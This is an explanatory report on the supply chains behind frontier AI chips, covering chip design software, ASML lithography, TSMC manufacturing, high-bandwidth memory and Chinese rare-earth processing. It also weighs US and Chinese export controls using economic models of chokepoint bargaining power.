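# The supply chains behind frontier AI: EUV lithography, chip foundries and rare-earth processing

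## How an AI chip is made and which countries control each step

Companies train and run frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, on specialised processors called AI accelerators. No country makes these processors alone. American firms design most of them with American software, a Dutch company builds the machines that print their finest patterns, a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, and South Korean firms supply most of the memory. China wants to carry out every step at home but cannot buy the most advanced Dutch machines. It has a strong position in rare earths, a group of metals used in motors, lasers, missiles and the tools of many industries, including chipmaking. A choke point is a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that they or their governments can cut others off. The United States and its allies control some choke points and China controls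 others, and analysts disagree about whose matter more.

Developers use computing power to make AI models more capable. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve its predictions, and more computation allows for a larger model, more data or longer practice on hard problems. Answering users also takes computation, so a developer with more accelerators can run more copies of a trained model or let each copy work on a problem for longer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most accelerators, took in nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and demand for AI processors kept its main advanced production lines fully booked, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

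### Design and raw silicon

An accelerator starts as a design, and the firm that sells it usually owns no factory. Nvidia and AMD work this way, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators for their own data centres. A flagship chip contains 50 to 200 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, which is too many to lay out by hand. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns the description into a layout. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts the combined market share of three vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, at over 85%. Synopsys and Cadence are American. Siemens EDA belongs to a German group but grew out of an American company and is still based in the United States.

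Customers rarely leave these design-software vendors. Design takes 12 to 24 months, and each program feeds the next, so replacing one means rerunning every later stage. The manufacturer also accepts a design only if the customer has checked it with specified programs. At the most advanced level, Kundojjala and colleagues put the cost of a mistake found only in finished silicon at $50–100 million and the delay at 6 to 12 months, which makes customers reluctant to try an unfamiliar supplier.

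The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. TSMC is the largest. The foundry works on wafers, discs of extremely pure silicon up to 300 mm across, which it buys from other companies. According to Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), five manufacturers meet roughly 75% of world demand: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, SK Siltron of South Korea and Siltronic of Germany. Wacker, also German, says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it is the world's largest supplier of chip-grade polysilicon, the raw material of wafers, citing its own analysis.

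### Printing the pattern

A foundry builds a chip in layers, and most layers go through much the same cycle. A deposition tool lays a thin film of material on the wafer, and a second tool coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then prints the layer's pattern onto the coating by shining light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the pattern. Developing removes parts of the coating, and an etching tool removes the film left bare. The cycle repeats dozens of times, and each layer has to line up with those below it to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). An advanced wafer spends months in the factory.

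Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan supply most deposition and etching tools, though their shares vary considerably by type of tool. Lithography is far more concentrated. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) describes the two types of machine that matter for advanced chips. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a layer of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the focus. ASML, a Dutch company, has 98.7% of that market, and Nikon of Japan is the only other notable maker. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose much shorter wavelength can print finer features in a single exposure. ASML is their only commercial supplier. Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

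The older machines can do part of the newer machines' work through multipatterning, in which a foundry prints one layer in several passes. Each pass fills in lines between those already printed, producing finer features than a single exposure can. This adds steps to each layer and creates more chances for error.

### Nodes, yield and what a finer process buys

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing technology a node and name it in nanometres, such as 7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. A smaller number means a later generation with more tightly packed transistors, but it no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the chip, and one company's 2 nm node may differ from another's. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and earned its first revenue from 2 nm in the second quarter of 2026. Low and colleagues put China's most advanced node at 7 nm.

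A finer node gives more computation per watt because its transistors use less energy each time they switch. That energy is roughly proportional to the capacitance of the transistor and its wiring (how much charge they hold at a given voltage) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Smaller parts have less capacitance, and better transistors can also run at a slightly lower voltage. Lowering the voltage by 10% cuts the energy per switch by about 19%. TSMC advertises that its 3 nm process uses up to 30% less power than its 5 nm process at the same speed and fits up to 70% more logic in the same area. For a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity, such a power saving translates fairly directly into more computing.

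The gain per dollar comes mainly from area. A foundry charges by the wafer, so the more working chips come off each one, the less each costs. The share of the chips on a wafer that work is the yield, and it falls steeply as chips get bigger, because a single speck of dust or misprinted line can ruin the whole chip. A textbook approximation is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A the area of the chip and D the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Take an accelerator of 8 square centimetres, about the largest a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and 0.1 defects per square centimetre. A 300 mm wafer holds about 65 such chips, 45% of them work, and the foundry gets 29 good ones. If a finer node squeezes the same design into half the area, the wafer holds about 143, the yield rises to 67%, and 96 chips work, more than three times as many.

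Real gains are smaller because some circuits, especially memory cells, hardly shrink any more, a new node usually starts with more defects than a mature one, and each wafer costs more. Designers also make imperfect chips usable by switching off the damaged parts. They tend to use the extra room for more transistors and keep the chip large, so buyers get more computation per chip at a price that rises more slowly. Still, a foundry that has to stay on an older node, or that reaches a newer one only with extra passes and a poor yield, pays more for each unit of computation.

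TSMC earns most foundry revenue. TrendForce puts its share at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry. These figures cover all kinds of chips, including phone processors and chips made on old nodes, and TSMC's share of AI accelerators alone is higher. TSMC does have competitors in the most advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, notes that Samsung has won orders for AI accelerators, including one of Nvidia's.

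### Testing, memory, packaging and the server

The foundry or a contractor tests every chip before cutting up the wafer, and tests again after packaging. The early test saves money because a faulty processor found only after packaging may have to be scrapped along with the expensive memory packaged with it. Advantest (2026), a Japanese company, estimates that it had 66% of the market for testers of processors and similar complex chips in 2025, with a majority of the business in AI accelerators. Its main rival is Teradyne of the United States. Counterpoint Research's *Semiconductor Test Equipment Makers’ 2024 Performance* (2025) puts the two companies' combined share of all chip-testing equipment at more than 90%. Testing is indispensable, but the whole market for processor testers was only about $6.9 billion in 2025, roughly a sixth of what TSMC earns in a quarter.

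A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if it had to wait for ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor, with many short connections between the two. The stacked chips are DRAM, the working memory found in any computer, and their makers also use EUV machines. S&P Global (2026) reports that memory makers have moved capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM as AI orders have grown.

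Three firms supply practically all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung's HBM revenue reached $8.7 billion in the third quarter, against $7.6 billion for SK hynix. The estimate is rough because it is based on regional export statistics, but both companies are South Korean, so the country's position hardly depends on which of them leads. China's CXMT had 10% of the overall DRAM market in the second quarter, up from 4% a year earlier, but no visible share of HBM.

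Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one unit. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the chips sit side by side on a thin slice of silicon with fine wiring, which carries data between them far faster than a circuit board could. TSMC packages most leading accelerators itself. The other large packaging company, ASE, is also Taiwanese and packages and tests chips under contract. Lai (2025), in *Global ‘Foundry 2.0’ Market’s Q3 2025 Revenue Surges 17% YoY*, credits TSMC and ASE with driving growth in a market that Counterpoint defines to include packaging. Finally, manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the finished accelerators on boards, add networking, power supply and cooling, and ship the servers to data centres. All three are Taiwanese but have factories in several countries.

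| Step | Leading firms and home countries | Share | Period and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German-owned, based in the US) | over 85% together | May 2026, Kundojjala and colleagues |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO (Japan); GlobalWafers (Taiwan); SK Siltron (South Korea); Siltronic (Germany) | about 75% together | 2025, Siltronic |
| Lithography, EUV | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | June 2026, Low and colleagues |
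| Lithography, immersion DUV | ASML (Netherlands) | 98.7% | June 2026, Low and colleagues |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | differs by type of tool | – |
| Chip manufacture (foundry) | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% | Q2 2026, TrendForce |
| Testers for processors | Advantest (Japan) | 66% | 2025, Advantest |
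| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%; 33%; 18% | Q2 2026, Counterpoint Research |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE (Taiwan) | most AI accelerators (TSMC) | – |
| AI servers | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan) | most assembly | – |

The only Chinese firm in the table is SMIC, at 5.4%. China's weight lies further back, in materials.

### Rare earths, from mine to magnet

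Rare earths are 17 metals: the 15 lanthanides, scandium and yttrium. They are not especially rare. The difficulty, according to Sanderson's *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026), is separating them from one another on a commercial scale and refining them to high purity. They occur together in the same minerals in very uneven proportions, so a company cannot mine only the ones it wants. In average monazite, one of the main ores, cerium makes up 43% of the rare earth content and terbium 0.05%, or about 860 tonnes of cerium for each tonne of terbium. The market has a lasting surplus of cerium and lanthanum and a shortage or near-shortage of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium.

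Most of the value of rare earths comes from their use in permanent magnets. The strongest of these magnets are based on neodymium and praseodymium, two of the plentiful light rare earths. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium keeps them from losing their strength in a hot motor. These four metals account for over 90% of the value of rare earth compounds.

Magnet production starts when a mining company digs up ore or clay and concentrates the rare earths in it. A separation plant splits the mixture into single elements, usually as oxides, in a chemical process that can take hundreds of stages. Another plant turns the oxide into metal, and an alloy maker melts the metal with iron and boron. The magnet maker grinds the alloy to powder, presses it, and heats it until the grains fuse into a solid block. China leads at every step, but its plants depend on heavy rare earths imported from Myanmar,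 whose clays are the world's biggest source of them.

China's lead extends to goods made later in the supply chain. Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* argues that China used its control of raw materials to become the main manufacturer of intermediate products such as magnets, LEDs and battery materials. Rhodium Group also includes silicon wafers, but this fits solar wafers much better than chip wafers, whose five leading producers, according to Siltronic, are all from outside China.

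### Export controls, licences and rules that reach abroad

Governments turn these positions into policy through export controls, laws that forbid selling certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence to do so. Licensing lets officials decide case by case, so they can approve quickly, ask for more paperwork, or refuse one customer and approve another without changing the law. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of seven medium and heavy rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, but not for neodymium or praseodymium. Sanderson found that Chinese magnet exports for the full year were hardly affected, while exports of heavy rare earth oxides fell, especially to Japan and the United States. British companies mainly faced late deliveries rather than a complete cut-off, although the firms interviewed for the study were not a representative sample of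 those affected. The legal basis for the controls is that the metals are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. The line between the two is often vague, which gives officials considerable discretion.

An ordinary export control covers goods that leave the country, while an extraterritorial rule also covers goods made abroad with the controlling country's inputs or technology. The American version, the foreign direct product rule, can require a US licence for a foreign-made chip if it was made with specified American software or technology, or if the factory that made it depends on American equipment. Because American companies supply design software and etching tools to the chip industry, the rule can cover practically every advanced chip in the world. The United States used it in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications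 company, although neither firm is American and the chips never entered the United States. For EUV, it instead pressed the Dutch government to block a sale to China in 2019, and no EUV machine has gone there since.

China has started to write similar rules. In October 2025 it announced controls that would have applied to foreign magnet and semiconductor makers using its rare earths, but then suspended the controls. On 24 February 2026 it prohibited dual-use exports to 20 Japanese firms and also restricted foreign companies from selling to them. Rhodium Group says enforcement has been limited so far, partly because the Chinese commerce ministry lacks qualified staff abroad to check who ends up using the goods, a shortage Beijing is working to fix.

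China depends on foreign lithography. Its foundries reach 7 nm with immersion DUV machines that come mostly from ASML, and the Dutch government controls further deliveries. Low and colleagues judge that China cannot effectively go below 7 nm without EUV. The rest of the world depends on Chinese mineral processing, and trade in the metals alone understates how much. Rhodium Group finds that the world generally imports more critical minerals from China inside magnets, wafers and batteries than as raw or refined material.

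## How control of a supply becomes bargaining power

A government that can stop the sale of a scarce input may be able to win concessions in return for keeping it on sale. How much it can win depends on how well the buyer would manage without the input, how much a cut-off would hurt the seller's own economy, and whether the buyer believes the threat.

### From trade dependence to network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the first modern account of this power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Germany had used trade to put pressure on its neighbours before the Second World War, and Hirschman traced its power to unequal dependence. Trade between a large country and a small one may be a minor part of the large country's total but most of the small country's, so an interruption hurts the small country far more. He advised small countries not to do too much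 of their trade with any one great power. He also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is, which economists now use mainly to measure how far a few firms dominate a market (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, 2025).

Ernest Liu and David Yang have since tested Hirschman's predictions with modern trade data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than expected for the size of its economy. But measures of total trade can miss a single indispensable machine or metal.

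*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) moved the focus from pairs of countries to networks. Companies looking for efficiency tend to route their business through a few hubs, because large suppliers have lower costs, learn faster and attract still more customers. A government with authority over a hub can use it as a weapon in two ways, even though governments did not design hubs for that purpose. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which some 11,000 financial institutions sent payment messages in 2016. Export licensing also has a limited panopticon effect, since applicants usually have to say who will use the goods and for what.

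In their account, a government can use a hub as leverage only if it has legal or physical jurisdiction over it and institutions that can give orders to the companies involved. The United States, for example, could gather information from American internet companies but had no legal means to make them cut other countries off. Where several governments share control, they may have to act together. Both conditions matter for chips and minerals. The only maker of EUV machines is under Dutch jurisdiction, so the United States needs either Dutch cooperation or an extraterritorial rule. China has jurisdiction over the separation plants on its territory, but it has less control over what foreign buyers do with the metals because it has too few staff abroad.

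Farrell and Newman also say their theory does not apply to some markets, such as oil, which has so many sellers that no single point controls it. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) objects that Farrell and Newman explain a target's response by its place in the network and leave out its internal politics. This omission matters because two equally dependent governments may respond quite differently to the same demand.

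### A threat and its use

Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger have modeled this idea mathematically. Their current examples in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) include American pressure on allies to control technology exports and Chinese threats to restrict rare earths.

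A country threatened with a cut-off can meet the demand and keep the supply, or refuse and lose it. It has reason to comply only if meeting the demand would harm it less than the cut-off would, so the harm from a cut-off limits what anyone can extract by threatening one. The threatening government can raise this limit by making refusal more painful or compliance more attractive, for instance with aid or access to technology.

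When a threat to cut off a supply succeeds, the target gives way, the goods keep moving, and the seller loses no business. Carrying out the threat harms both sides and gives the target a strong reason to find another supplier. Some governments still cut off a supply, to deny the other side a capability rather than to win a concession. The refusal to sell EUV machines to China works largely in this way. Once such a ban is in force, the government can bargain with it only by offering to lift it, which is useless if it would never do so. When a threatened cut-off does not happen, it can be hard to tell whether the threat worked or was never meant seriously.

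A country can threaten a company or a government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) points out that a company weighs only its own loss, which may be much smaller than the value of its compliance to the threatening country. TSMC's loss of Huawei as a customer fits this pattern, since TSMC could hardly make advanced chips without American equipment. Threatening a government gives up some of that advantage but can reach companies over which the threatening country has little direct hold. A large country can also combine threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) attributes power to the ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships, so a dispute over minerals can spread to other trade.

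### What a cut-off costs the buyer

Suppose that a buyer gets an input from several suppliers whose products are similar but not identical. Economists often describe such a buyer with a constant elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how readily it switches. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others', the buyer's purchases from that supplier fall by about s% relative to its other purchases. The buyer's price index, P, is the lowest cost of one unit of the combined input:

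P^(1 − s) = a₁p₁^(1 − s) + a₂p₂^(1 − s) + …

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the suppliers' prices, and the constants a₁, a₂ and so on reflect how useful each product is to the buyer. Each supplier's share of the buyer's spending equals its own term divided by the whole sum. A supplier that refuses to sell has, in effect, an infinite price, and its term becomes zero as long as s is greater than 1. (At 1 or below, losing any one supplier would stop production altogether.) If suppliers with a combined spending share w vanish and the other prices stay the same, the sum shrinks to (1 − w) times its old value. The price index therefore rises by the factor

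P after / P before = (1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

The table gives this factor for several values of w and s. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates for any chip or mineral. The columns for 1.78 and 6 use elasticities from Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), who adopt 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*.

| Share of spending cut off (w) | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
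|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 2.24 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 19 | 3.16 | 1.58 |
| 99% | about 370 | 10 | 2.51 |

Most of a seller's bargaining power comes from the last few points of market share, because the buyer's cost depends on how much supply is left from other sellers. With s = 3, a seller with 90% of the market can multiply that cost by 3.16. Raising its share to 99% lets it multiply the cost by another 3.16, because the supply from other sellers shrinks to a tenth of what it was.

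By the same arithmetic, a dominant seller loses much of its power when a small competitor grows. If the competitor's share rises from 1% to 10%, the dominant seller can threaten to multiply the buyer's cost by only a little over three, rather than ten. The competitor gains hardly any power of its own, because losing its 10% would raise the buyer's cost by only about 5%. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a second supplier with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the pressure. Similarly, if the members of an alliance together control 99% of the market and one with 9 points leaves, the rest lose most of their power.

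This result assumes a buyer too small to affect world prices. A supplier with 10% of the market can supply one small country that has been cut off, but it cannot serve everyone who has lost access to the other 90%, and its price would rise sharply if they all turned to it. For buyers as large as the United States or China, a small alternative supplier is worth less than the formula implies, unless it can expand quickly.

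The answer also depends on how the market is defined. If it includes only EUV machines, ASML's share makes w = 1 and the formula gives an infinite cost. In practice, a chipmaker without EUV uses immersion DUV and pays more for each working chip. Defining the market too broadly can have the opposite effect and understate a supplier's power. Clayton and colleagues estimate from 2019 data that nearly all of China's power comes from manufacturing, while finance is an important source of American power, especially when allies join in. But they warn that their broad sectors may hide Chinese control of narrower inputs such as rare earths.

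A supplier can have bargaining power even when its input is a small part of a buyer's costs. Suppose an input makes up 1% of a manufacturer's costs and its price rises tenfold. If the manufacturer can substitute other inputs so that this one's share of costs stays at 1%, total costs rise by about 2.3%. If every product needs a fixed amount of the input, total costs rise by 9%. If the manufacturer cannot get the input and has no replacement, production stops.

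### How fallback positions divide the gains

The loss from a cut-off limits what a threat can achieve, but it does not determine how two sides that each have something to offer will divide the gains from a deal. Clayton and colleagues let only one country make threats and leave rivalry between several such powers to later research. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution is a simple way to model the two-sided case. If the sides can divide the gains freely, each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds.

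Suppose countries A and B can share 100 if they agree, but without a deal A would have 20 and B would have 40. The deal adds 40, and if they split that gain equally, A ends up with 40 and B with 60. Now suppose A builds a stockpile that would leave it with 40 if talks failed. The deal then adds only 20, so each side ends up with 50, and A has gained 10 without using the stockpile.

| Illustrative case | A without a deal | B without a deal | A with a deal | B with a deal |
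|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A has a stockpile | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| A can cut off B at no cost to itself | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| A can cut off B, but loses 20 by doing so | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

A stockpile improves A's share as much as a threat to cut off supply that A could carry out without loss to itself. But if the talks collapse, the two countries still have 80 between them with the stockpile, compared with 40 after a cut-off. In the last row, a cut-off that hurts A as much as B leaves the division unchanged, so the damage to the target is a poor measure of bargaining power.

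### Time, cost, credibility and repeated use

These calculations compare having the supply with not having it, and do not cover the transition between the two. Clayton and colleagues estimate losses over the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases, and list the time needed to build new capacity as a subject for further work. In the first weeks after a cut-off, a buyer may have no substitute, but some years later, once new plants are running and products have been redesigned, it may switch easily. In the table above, that resembles a move from the column for 1.78 towards the column for 6, which lowers the cost of losing 90% of supply from a factor of 19 to 1.58. Stocks also affect the timing, since a factory that has lost a material can run until its stores are empty. A factory that cannot buy new machines can keep using its old ones as long as it can get parts and service.

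Restricting supply also hurts the seller. Its companies lose customers and may have to sell elsewhere at lower prices, and the target may retaliate. This makes a threat less credible, since a government whose threat has failed may prefer not to carry it out. Clayton and colleagues see reputation as a partial remedy, because a government that carries out one threat despite the harm to itself makes other targets take the next one more seriously.

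Building that reputation reduces the power it is meant to protect. Farrell and Newman expect targets, and governments that fear becoming targets, to look for ways around a hub once someone has used it for coercion. When the United States initially excluded ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from global supply chains in 2018, China appears to have begun seriously reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips. After a 2010 dispute with China, Japan similarly supported rare earth suppliers elsewhere. In the simplest model of Clayton and colleagues, countries cut themselves off completely from the dominant supplier merely because they expect pressure, and every country ends up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or prepared against it. The dominant country can do better by committing to limits on coercion, because others then have less reason to cut themselves off.

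Sellers can also slow the search for alternatives by keeping prices so low that new competitors lose money. Clayton and colleagues include subsidies of this kind among the ways a dominant country keeps others dependent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that control over the inputs to a general-purpose technology is durable and tends to entrench itself. This is in tension with Farrell and Newman's expectation of erosion, but the two can hold at different times. Private buyers have little reason to pay for a second supplier while the first is cheap and reliable. Once a government has cut them off, or looks likely to, the extra cost is easier to justify, though a new plant or machine still takes time to build.

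## Whose control is stronger: the two opposed cases

Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) asked whether American control of advanced chip technology or Chinese control of minerals gives more leverage. It left the question open because the answer would depend on enforcement, time and what third countries did. Some analysts have since argued that control of chipmaking will last but control of rare earths will not. Others consider China's position at least as strong, because a mineral cut-off does harm sooner and to more industries, and because Washington has already made concessions to avoid one.

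### Why control of chipmaking might last longer

Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, asks whose leverage would have lasted longer if both governments had pushed their controls to the limit in 2025. The paper compares the two sides on five tests: durability (how long the pressure lasts), replaceability (how hard it is to find a substitute), precision (whether the controls hit only their target), feedback (whether using the controls strengthens or weakens them) and sustainability (whether the country can afford to keep them up). Camba finds the American position stronger on all five.

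The argument about durability is that a rare earth cut-off does most of its damage at the start. Prices jump, governments offer money, and mines and refineries that could not compete with cheap Chinese supply become worth building. By some estimates, prices rose about tenfold after the 2010 dispute that led Japan to support suppliers outside China. Europe took less than two years to replace most of its Russian energy imports after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Camba expects new plants in Australia, Canada, Norway and Japan to weaken China's advantage if they reach planned capacity by the early 2030s, but China would still have several years to use that advantage.

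On this account, chip controls last longer because they keep Chinese companies from learning. In the 1990s and 2000s, American telecommunications firms moved production to China, where Huawei and ZTE picked up their expertise and used it to displace them. Tesla's Chinese suppliers learned its production methods in much the same way. Camba thinks Washington has now blocked this kind of learning for advanced chips, design software and lithography. In lithography, it is fully blocked only for EUV, since Chinese foundries already run ASML's immersion machines.

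How easily a country can replace a supplier depends on what it would have to learn or build. Rare earth deposits are plentiful outside China, with more than 200 enriched mineral districts in the United States alone, and Western chemists developed the main separation methods decades ago. Camba blames the lack of plants mostly on cheap and reliable Chinese imports, and cites the American synthetic rubber programme of the 1940s and the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020 as proof that governments can build quickly under pressure. Stocks would cover part of the wait, as Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply for their electric and hybrid cars. But Camba concedes that dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace, because their chemistry is complex, their markets are small and nearly all processing is in China. China requires export licences for both metals, so this exception covers much of what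 is in dispute.

China has far fewer alternatives in chips. Camba puts the American and allied share of chipmaking equipment at roughly 90% and says that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have postponed major training runs. He cites a median estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced processors into China in 2024, or 6 to 10% of the country's AI computing capacity. Legal sales may now matter more. A House committee counted nearly 900,000 AI chips that Washington approved for sale to China in six months, according to a November 2026 Reuters headline listed on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

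American officials can target their controls precisely by setting limits on a chip's density, computing power or connection speed. Chinese firms can then buy weaker American processors that are still better than domestic ones, and so stay dependent on American hardware and software. A rare earth ban is much cruder. Camba argues that it would cause hoarding inside China and raise prices for China's own magnet and motor makers, citing a rise of about 40% in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025. But neither metal needed an export licence, and an export ban should normally leave more material in China, so the rise shows that Chinese prices are volatile but is weak evidence of whom a ban would hurt.

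The feedback argument is that every Chinese restriction strengthens support in both American parties for mines and refineries elsewhere, while Chinese purchases of permitted chips help American companies pay for the next generation. This holds only while the sales continue, so it doesn't support a complete ban. It also leaves out the money that American controls have drawn into Chinese chipmaking. According to the Carnegie Endowment, state-backed investors started an $8.2 billion fund after one round of restrictions. Both kinds of control push the target to find substitutes, so Camba's conclusion rests mainly on replaceability, the claim that a lithography machine is much harder to copy than a separation plant.

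On sustainability, Camba argues that China's refineries have become costly to run. Decades of acid leaching and waste dumping have polluted water and soil in Inner Mongolia and the south, and the clean-up is narrowing China's price advantage. The United States can draw on large technology companies and deep capital markets to keep its lead. But higher costs in China help foreign refineries only if Chinese producers pass them on, and China built its position partly by flooding the world market.

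Camba argues that the chip controls will last only if the allies coordinate. If they fall out or carry out their plans badly, China could make a limited recovery, which Camba expects to be temporary. The comparison also assumes outright bans, which China has mostly avoided. Two months earlier, Camba (2025) had argued that regulation, rather than an embargo, lets Beijing shape how foreign firms adapt. A licensing system that keeps most factories supplied gives their owners less reason to pay for an alternative, so it may lose its effect more slowly than the ban in Camba's five tests.

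### The campaign for tighter tool controls

Advocates in Washington emphasize control over the machines that make chips. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a House subcommittee that controls on chipmaking equipment were the "single most decisive leverage point" the United States has in its technology competition with China. The reasoning is that nobody can make advanced chips without American and allied tools, which China finds unusually hard to build for itself. McGuire judged that the existing controls had slowed China but still had too many gaps.

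The House Select Committee on the CCP documented the largest of these gaps. In 2024 Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading suppliers, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The committee's *Selling the Forges of the Future* (2025) treats this equipment as a crucial choke point, and the committee found that ASML sold most of that year's immersion DUV machines to China. The committee takes the purchases as evidence that China depends on foreign tools. The purchases also gave Chinese foundries a large stock of machines that a ban on new sales would not affect.

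Members of both parties responded by introducing the MATCH Act in April 2026. The bill would bar sales of immersion DUV machines to anywhere in China, end foreign servicing at the plants of five Chinese chipmakers, and extend American rules to foreign-made tools if allies did not act within 150 days. In the Senate Democrats' release *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Andy Kim argues that controlling advanced chips is not enough if China gains the means to make them. In the same release, Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, credits the tool controls directly with American leadership in AI.

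The servicing ban is aimed at the machines China already owns. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) calls the tools the "single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain, because DUV machines need constant attention from the engineers who build them. The group says that without that attention, Huawei's machines could be obsolete within a few years. FDD Action lobbies for the bill and gives no data on how quickly an unserviced machine fails. If the estimate is right, a tool ban could reduce China's present output as well as its future growth. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reported that two weeks after introducing the bill, its sponsors circulated a draft without two strongly opposed provisions.

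### Why China's control might be at least as strong

A mineral cut-off takes effect sooner than a ban on new machines. China's licensing rules of April 2025 covered magnets as well as minerals. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages that threatened to halt production, and the Trump administration moved quickly to negotiate a 90-day truce, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

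Such a shortage can be severe even when overall trade figures barely change. China's magnet exports hardly fell in 2025, as Sanderson found, but its yttrium exports to the United States fell from 333 tons in the eight months before the controls began to 17 tons in the eight months after, according to CSIS. That is a drop from about 42 tons a month to 2. Aircraft engine makers use yttrium in coatings that keep hot parts from melting, and warned that they might have to stop making some products. Exports recovered only to 20 tons in February 2026, several months into the trade truce.

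An analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion to Camba's on durability. It calls American choke points fragile because they rest on high technology, and China's "extraordinarily durable" because they rest on dirty industrial processes. It implies that a determined rival can close a technical lead, whereas few companies want to enter an unpleasant business with thin profits, even when they know how.

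The damage from a mineral cut-off would also spread well beyond chips. CSIS's *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025) lists F-35 fighters, submarines, Tomahawk missiles and radar among the systems that need rare earths. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) adds cars, medical devices, lasers and spacecraft. In *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy*, Matthews (2025) sees the effect on weapons alone as a risk to long-term American strategy. Semafor's *The US is paying the price for complacency with China* calls China's extraterritorial rules "more potent" than America's because rare earths go into almost every high-tech product.

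China could withhold more than rare earths. It has more than 70% of world mining or refining for 17 of the 34 materials on the EU's critical list, according to Teer (2026) in *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*. Beijing could extend its controls to 11 more materials, or use its list of over 800 dual-use goods, which also covers chemicals and other manufacturing inputs. CFR's *U.S. Economic Security* puts American dependence on China at 99% for heavy rare earths, 60% for chemicals used in chips and data centres, and 30% for printed circuit boards.

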